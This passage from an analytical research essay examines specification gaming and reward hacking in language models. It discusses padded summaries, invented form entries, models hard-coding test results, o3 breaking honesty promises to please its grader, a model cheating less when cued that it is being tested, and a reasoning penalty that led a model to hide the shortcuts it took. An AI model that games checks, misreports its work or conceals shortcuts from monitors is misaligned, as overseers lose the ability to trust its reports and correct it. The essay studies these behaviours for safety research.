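The boat, the arm and the rubric-trained model each come from a training process that worked on the very proxy in the table. The model that pads a summary or fills in a root cause may never have seen that rule before. To count these two cases as specification gaming, one has to accept four premises:

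1. The rule is a literal specification of part of the task.
2. The text satisfies the rule.
3. The text does not achieve what the rule was for.
4. Some earlier process favoured outputs that satisfy rules of this kind, and this is why the model wrote the text.

The definition from Krakovna and colleagues covers only the first three premises, and without the fourth it is too broad. A short script that enters "software" in every form satisfies the schema but gives the company no information about the cause. If "software" were removed from the list, the script would fail, whereas a model that had learned to satisfy forms would enter something else. An optimiser found the loopholes in the boat and arm examples, so the fourth premise separates them from the script.

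### Where the definition fits directly

A rubric-trained model meets all four premises. The rubric is the specification, and training raises the model's score on it. In the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges who did not see the rubric usually preferred the original model's answers, so the intended outcome did not follow. The score that rose was the one the reinforcement learning rewarded. General safety disclaimers in medical answers work much like the targets in the lagoon, because they are easy to add and earn points in nearly every answer.

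Weak verifiers often gave credit for criteria that an answer had not met, which complicates the comparison. Those answers don't satisfy the rubric as written, but the model's reward came from the verifier's marks, not the rubric's wording. Krakovna and colleagues describe a closely parallel case in which people judged by camera whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The agent learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. They count this as specification gaming because the specification includes the reward that the agent learned from people's judgements.

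### Padding and required fields

Both writing-time cases easily meet the first three premises. The padding reaches the minimum length and "software" passes the schema, but the reader learns nothing about the failure from either.

There is also good evidence for the fourth premise in the case of padding. Singhal and colleagues traced longer answers to reward models that favoured length. A model trained with such a reward model already tends to add text that contains nothing new. This tendency may not explain every padded summary, because a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also write more when told to.

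There is less evidence for the required field. Some researchers, including Lu and colleagues with schemas and Pyatkin and colleagues with checkable rules, rewarded models for passing the check, so the fourth premise holds for those models. Outsiders can't tell whether it holds for GPT-5.5 and other commercial models.

A model could also learn to fill in every field in at least two other ways. It could have imitated its training text, where completed forms are probably far more common than forms that leave a field blank and explain why. Or every form in training could have had an honest answer for every field, which would make this a case of goal misgeneralization, like the agent that trained only on tasks it could finish.

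*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) usefully distinguishes reward hacking, which is already visible in training, from a wrongly generalised goal, which appears only when conditions change. The difference matters to a developer because the two problems need different fixes. If the reward favours invented causes, the developer needs to correct it. If the reward was right but the forms were too easy, the developer should add forms that nobody can honestly complete. Wang and colleagues list reward hacking, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as synonymous or closely related terms, which is fine for a survey but hides this difference.

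A developer with access to training records could measure this instead of guessing. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for describing which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. One such trait could be filling in a field when the source doesn't contain the information.

### Four objections

A fixed model optimises nothing while it writes, and neither does the boat's agent after training. With its parameters frozen, the agent would still circle in the lagoon, and people call this gaming because of how the behaviour arose. The objection that a fixed model isn't optimising does show why the fourth premise needs evidence, because circling earns the same score the agent was trained on, whereas the incident form may be new to the model.

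The optimiser can also be outside the model. Suppose software rejects every list with fewer than three entries and prompts the model again until one passes. The software is selecting for outputs that satisfy the rule, as the retries in Barali and Paudel's study did, although the model never changes.

A model can be gaming a specification even when it does what it was told, because satisfying the letter of the instruction is part of the definition. The boat agent also did what its score rewarded. Krakovna and colleagues point out that finding a loophole is a good result for a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can raise a score. By the same reasoning, "software" is a good result for a developer who measures only schema compliance.

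However, a language model is usually also given the target in words, whereas nobody told the boat agent that it was in a race. A prompt that asks for an accurate report and attaches a form with no room for "unknown" contains two conflicting instructions, and a model that enters "software" has followed the one that a program can check. The objection does succeed when the person wants the rule itself followed, even if the resulting text is awkward.

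A behaviour can count as gaming even when the model lacks skill at the intended task. The arm flipped the brick partly because stacking is much harder, and Krakovna and colleagues still count the flip as gaming. They add that a weaker algorithm might never find an intricate loophole. Lack of skill is a better excuse when the model can't produce the honest alternative. In a text, that alternative is usually easy to write, such as "The log shows no cause." GPT-5.5 hardly ever invented reactions in prose, so it could recognise that the evidence was missing. A model that also invents them in prose may not have noticed, and in that case the form contributes little to the invention. Failing to reach a length target isn't gaming either, because a text that is too short doesn't satisfy even the literal rule.

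A person chose the form, but this doesn't weaken the comparison, because people also chose the boat's score and the arm's rewards. Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, so a designer's mistake is the normal cause. At the company, the person who chose the form is therefore responsible for adding "unknown" to the list.

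This objection is strong when a decoder enforces the schema. The boat could have raced, but a model whose software masks every honest entry cannot produce the intended outcome, so it would be misleading to say that it games the form. When the schema is only in the prompt, the model can still refuse or explain, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with PhantomFill's required fields.

### When an escape value goes unused

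Allowing an escape value can help separate these explanations, because "unknown" then satisfies the form as well as "software" does. GPT-5.5 stopped inventing reactions in PhantomFill when it had this option, so it is the best candidate for specification gaming at writing time.

Most of the open models in that study invented an answer even when the form accepted an escape value. The rule can't explain this, since an honest entry would have satisfied it equally well. This is therefore evidence against the view that the models were gaming the form they were given.

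The model may still be acting on a specification from training. If graders gave credit for concrete answers and none for "I don't know", as most popular benchmarks do, naming a sentiment would have scored better than admitting uncertainty. But the same behaviour could come from imitation, from wrongly treating like counts as evidence of opinions, or from misinterpreting the escape value, which the clearer prompt in Barali and Paudel's study may have prevented. The form did not force the model to name a sentiment, since the escape value was available, but we can't tell from this which training, if any, rewarded that answer.

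To help settle this, a researcher could give the same unanswerable forms, always with an escape value, to versions of one model saved during training. If invented entries were rare before reinforcement learning and common after it, this would suggest that the rewards caused them. If they were just as common before, the cause lay in earlier stages of training. An outsider could try this on the published versions of OLMo 3.

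### From harmless metrics to other behaviour

Some experiments bear on whether gaming a text metric and gaming a reward have a common cause. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on poor answers to harmless requests, such as a request for a poem. Each answer exploited a scoring method that the user had described. The models then exploited scoring methods in new tasks, and GPT-4.1 also gave harmful answers to questions that involved no scoring. Meek and colleagues cite this work when discussing the danger that undetected reward hacking can lead to broader misbehaviour.

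Taylor and colleagues trained their models to imitate examples of gaming that the researchers had picked, so the models didn't discover the tricks through reward. The result suggests that gaming can spread once a model has learned it, even if the first metric it gamed was unimportant. It doesn't show that an ordinary length limit teaches a model to game, or that a model that pads a summary will misbehave elsewhere.

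Meek and colleagues looked for a common cause inside a model, using 103 transcripts in which Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, worked on programming tasks with deliberately faulty tests. The model could pass those tests only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected results, and it passed them in 42 of the transcripts. They compared the model's activations in passages where it cheated with those in passages where it declined to, and used the difference to find a direction *v* associated with cheating.

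While the model works, software measures how far the current activation *h* points in that direction. If this amount, *p*, is above a threshold τ, the software removes the excess:

*h* ← *h* − max(0, *p* − τ)*v*.

The intervention changes nothing below the threshold, which limits the damage to the model's other abilities. Directions found in programming tasks also reduced reward hacking in tasks written in ordinary language, so the model may represent the two kinds of gaming in partly the same way. However, a direction that made the model more likely to decline any doubtful task could have a similar effect, and these results come from a single model.

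### Does the model track its grader?

A model can score well without any notion of a grader, as the boat agent surely did. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a more specific property, *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore had to make the model believe that the grader's rewards differed from the developers' intentions.

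They did this by training on invented documents. One copy of a model learned from documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Putting these claims in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. Both copies were then given a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

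Højmark and colleagues ran the test on early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% |
| late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Believing that the grader wanted the task finished barely changed that rate, whereas believing that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped the broken promises. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

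The researchers also tested choices with no moral weight, such as which style of loop to write. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences when they differed from those of users or developers. Behaviour changed comparatively little over the training run when the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties, so reinforcement learning had evidently not just made the model easier to influence with documents. In a separate test, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward-hack shifted toward the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

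These o3 versions are not the model that OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The effect may not be general. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, so it is weaker evidence than the original study.

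The result is still interesting alongside Yoon and colleagues' finding that OLMo 3 models satisfied more text rules but gave worse answers after reinforcement learning. If both findings hold for the same model versions, a model can learn to game text rules without learning to track its grader. Padding and filled fields would then be poor evidence that a model seeks reward.

The method could answer the question directly for forms. One copy of a model would learn that graders reward completed fields, and another that graders reward "unknown" when the source doesn't give the information. If the two copies filled in the same incident form differently, beliefs about graders would partly explain the false entries. If they filled it in the same way, the false entries would not depend on those beliefs.

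Released models can also react to signs of a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt a model into a shortcut and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative. The testing took only a couple of days, and this comparison covers one task. In some of the runs marked as cheating, Fable 5.2 had also misdescribed the numbers in its own code, so the grader at first seemed to have marked those runs wrongly.

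Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news if the models behave the same way when nothing suggests a test. If they might not, low rates of cheating are harder to interpret.

### Penalising the mention of a shortcut

Google accidentally tested the effect of penalising a model for discussing shortcuts in its reasoning, when a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage about it from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During a small training run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts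 that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The percentages of unmentioned shortcuts are shares of all shortcuts, so they understate the growth in unmentioned shortcuts if the total also grew. Suppose the total rose by the same 26%, from 100 shortcuts to 126. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, roughly a fourfold increase, while the number mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because features associated with hacking are not a count of hacks.

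In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more shortcuts, since reinforcement learning can increase them anyway. The run was also small and did not contribute to any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

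The penalty in effect required that the reasoning not mention shortcuts. A model can meet that requirement by taking no shortcuts or, more easily, by not mentioning the ones it takes. A company that scores incident reports for containing no guesses runs the same risk, because a writer can satisfy the criterion by keeping a guess and deleting the word "probably".
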